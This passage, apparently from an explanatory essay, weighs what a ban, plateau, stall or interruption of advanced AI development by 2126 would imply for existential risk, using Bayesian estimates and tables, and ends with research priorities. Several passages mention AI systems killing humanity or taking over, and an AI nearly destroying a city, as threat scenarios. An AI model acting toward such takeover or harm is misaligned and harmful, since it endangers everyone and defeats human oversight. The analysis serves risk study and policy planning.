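(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 91 per cent.

Their expected background risk falls to 0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 10, or about 2.7 per cent. A technical plateau doesn't change the expected background risk if it is equally likely in both kinds of world. The next table adds guesses for stalled effort and interruption, which seem more likely in worlds that coordinate badly.

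| What people learn | Chance of this in a good coordinator | Chance of this in a bad coordinator | Chance that their world coordinates well | Expected background risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban | 30% | 3% | 91% | 2.7% |
| A technical plateau | 5% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| A stalled effort | 5% | 10% | 33% | 7.3% |
| An interruption | 2% | 10% | 17% | 8.7% |

The last row covers only future risk, not the damage the interruption has already done. A plateau might also be mildly good news if it showed that all important inventions, including new weapons, were getting harder to make.

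These figures exclude the risk from AI. If a ban had a 50 per cent chance of failing within the century, and the AI that followed carried a 9 per cent risk, that would add 4.5 percentage points to the total. This is more than the 3.3 points by which the ban lowered the estimate of background risk.

A government should not count those 3.3 points as a benefit of signing a treaty, either. In this example, a ban is a sign that the world was already fairly safe. The treaty would reduce the risk of war or pandemics only if countries relied on the same inspectors, communication channels and trust to manage those dangers too.

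### Whether skill at banning AI carries over

The calculation assumes that countries able to ban AI would also be good at preventing wars and pandemics. The online essay *Singleton* similarly says that a world government, or at least closer coordination, would reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, pandemics and new technologies together, with stable tyranny as the one important exception.

History only partly supports this. The Soviet Union supplied much of the vaccine used to eradicate smallpox, while its military laboratories developed smallpox as a weapon. It joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons but broke the one against biological weapons. Almost every country agreed in the late 1980s and 1990s to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but largely the same governments have made much slower progress on carbon dioxide. Substitutes for the ozone-damaging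 chemicals were fairly cheap, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Success in these cases seems to depend as much on the problem as on the countries involved.

Bostrom distinguishes agreement between governments from each government's ability to police its own people. As long as AI needs large data centres, banning it mostly requires agreement between governments. Skill at reaching such agreements might also help prevent a war between great powers. It might help less with stopping a small group from releasing an engineered virus, which depends much more on domestic policing. Bostrom also warns that better control at home could make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have relied on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens.

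Rulers might ban AI simply because it threatened their power, which would be little evidence that they would cooperate on anything else. Caplan claims in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously. A world run by such regimes might control AI strictly but ignore a new disease until it had spread.

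A ban would also be weaker evidence of good coordination if it followed a disaster so frightening that even badly coordinated countries banned AI. If their chance of a ban were 15 per cent instead of 3, learning of a ban would lower the expected risk only to 4.7 per cent. The update also shrinks in proportion if the real difference in risk between well and badly coordinated worlds is smaller than the assumed 8 points. If the difference is half that, which seems closer to the historical record than the full 8 points, learning of a ban lowers the expected risk by only about 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.3.

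### Whether lasting absence would be an existential catastrophe

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom listed permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. He divided it into three types: civilisation collapses and never recovers, levels off for good, or repeatedly collapses and recovers. A permanent ban would be the second type, and an endless series of interruptions would be the third.

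On this view, delay matters very little unless it becomes permanent, in which case it could be a catastrophe. Suppose a successful future would last a billion years. Starting it a century late would lose one ten-millionth of it, so a ban on advanced AI lasting until 2126 would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by even one in ten million.

The 2025 forum essay *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* takes the danger of permanence further by comparing two futures. In one, AI kills everyone this century and the future is worth nothing. In the other, people never develop advanced AI and live much as they do now for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ends civilisation. Because they never settle other stars, they achieve perhaps a billionth of what was possible. The essay argues that the two losses are about equally bad when measured against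 a future that achieves half of what was possible.

If the only choice were between launching AI now and never launching it, these numbers would justify accepting any risk of extinction up to about 99.9999998 per cent. But people who reject AI now can reconsider later. In the main example of the timing models, launching at once gave humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival, and waiting a century before launching gave 88 per cent. Now let *s* be the chance that the wait becomes permanent, and treat a permanent wait as worthless. Waiting is then better only if

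(1 − *s*) × 88 > 80,

which means that *s* must be below about 9 per cent. This is a strict limit. It supports the essay's warning that pauses carry risks of their own, and gives governments a reason to put an expiry date or a regular review into any ban.

The limit would be looser if humanity could reach a large future without advanced AI. Suppose a world that never built advanced AI could still achieve half as much if it survived the century. In the same example, waiting would then be better for any *s* below about 19 per cent. The essay says that a future without advanced AI means perpetual stagnation, but it gives little evidence that no other technology could take AI's place. Biologists might learn to enhance human intelligence, for example. Ships travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, and nobody has shown that building them would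 require advanced AI.

The essay may also be too pessimistic about natural disasters. If the natural risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, extinction would take about a million years on average, rather than 100,000. Human-made dangers are the more serious problem for a civilisation that stays on Earth.

Another essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, disputes the idea that a future in which AI kills everyone is worth nothing. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would leave a nearly lifeless planet, but AI systems that did so would presumably survive and might spread through space. If their lives were as valuable as human ones, never building AI could be a greater loss than being destroyed by it. However, nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or have lives worth living, and most people would object to human extinction even if they did.

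All these comparisons depend on how much weight one gives to people who may never exist. Extinction would kill about eight billion people alive now, whereas a permanent ban would kill nobody directly. Someone who thinks that possible people have no claim to be born will find extinction far worse. A ban might still harm the living by depriving them of treatments for ageing and disease.

H.F. asked others to consider a future in which humans remain the most intelligent species on Earth for more than 10,000 years and everyone still dies within about a century of birth. H.F. presented this as accepting the human condition. A reader replied that even people who care only about those who will exist anyway might have to give great weight to the far future, because it could contain enormous numbers of such people. This would be a reason to improve those people's lives, but not to create more people.

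### What each kind of failure means for priorities now

Nobody knows in 2026 whether advanced AI will arrive by 2126, so people choosing what to work on must allow for both outcomes. Lasting protection against other dangers deserves more attention than the chance of failure alone would suggest, because it prevents more risk if advanced AI doesn't arrive. A measure that permanently cuts the annual background risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent about 0.24 points of risk over 24 years if superintelligence arrived in 2050 and ended all other danger. If nobody built advanced AI by 2126, the same measure would prevent about 1 point over the century.

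With a 20 per cent chance of failure, the expected benefit over the century is

0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.39 points.

About half of this benefit comes from the worlds without advanced AI, though they are only a fifth of the total. If superintelligence removed only half the other dangers, those worlds would still account for nearly 30 per cent of the benefit. Measures that last only a few years gain nothing from this effect.

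Some biosecurity measures are lasting. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. He also proposes background checks for people who work in some biological laboratories. He recommends using times of relative peace to build better ways of settling disputes between countries. These could reduce the risk of nuclear war whether or not advanced AI arrived.

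Preventing a great war or pandemic is also the right response to the possibility that one would interrupt AI development. Spare chip factories and copies of technical knowledge might speed up recovery, but they would not prevent the deaths. If AI development had instead stalled because governments could no longer manage large projects, repairing those governments would matter more than restarting AI research.

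Cappelen and colleagues think that if AI reaches a technical plateau, very little work is needed to stop it from destroying humanity. Safety researchers could then turn to lesser harms, such as misinformation and people losing the ability to do things for themselves. This advice is sound only if the plateau is permanent. People living through a temporary plateau could not tell it from a permanent one, so a few researchers should keep preparing for a breakthrough.

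Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing AI accidents may make a ban on advanced AI less likely. They imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and developers go on to build something more powerful. Letting a disaster happen would be monstrous, and its political effects would be hard to predict. But Cappelen and colleagues also say that a narrow escape might be enough to persuade people to support a ban. AI companies could therefore publish detailed accounts of near-accidents, and governments could agree in advance how to respond to them.

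Preparing for a late arrival of advanced AI requires different work from preparing for an early one. Forethought thinks that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover should generally concentrate on the next few years, while plans that take longer to have an effect suit later dates. Its examples of slower plans include introducing students to the subject, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building up AI safety research in China. It also estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future would be 55 to 90 per cent more valuable if AI research were fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2045. This is mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence at the later date. The estimate can't be extended to the 2090s, because nobody can predict which countries will lead then or how they will be governed.

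A researcher who is 30 in 2026 would be 94 in 2090, so preparing for advanced AI that arrives that late would require institutions that can keep recruiting and training researchers for decades. If AI progress plateaued, those researchers would have no advanced AI to study and little idea of what it would look like. General methods for testing unfamiliar systems might therefore be more useful to them than detailed knowledge of the models of 2026.
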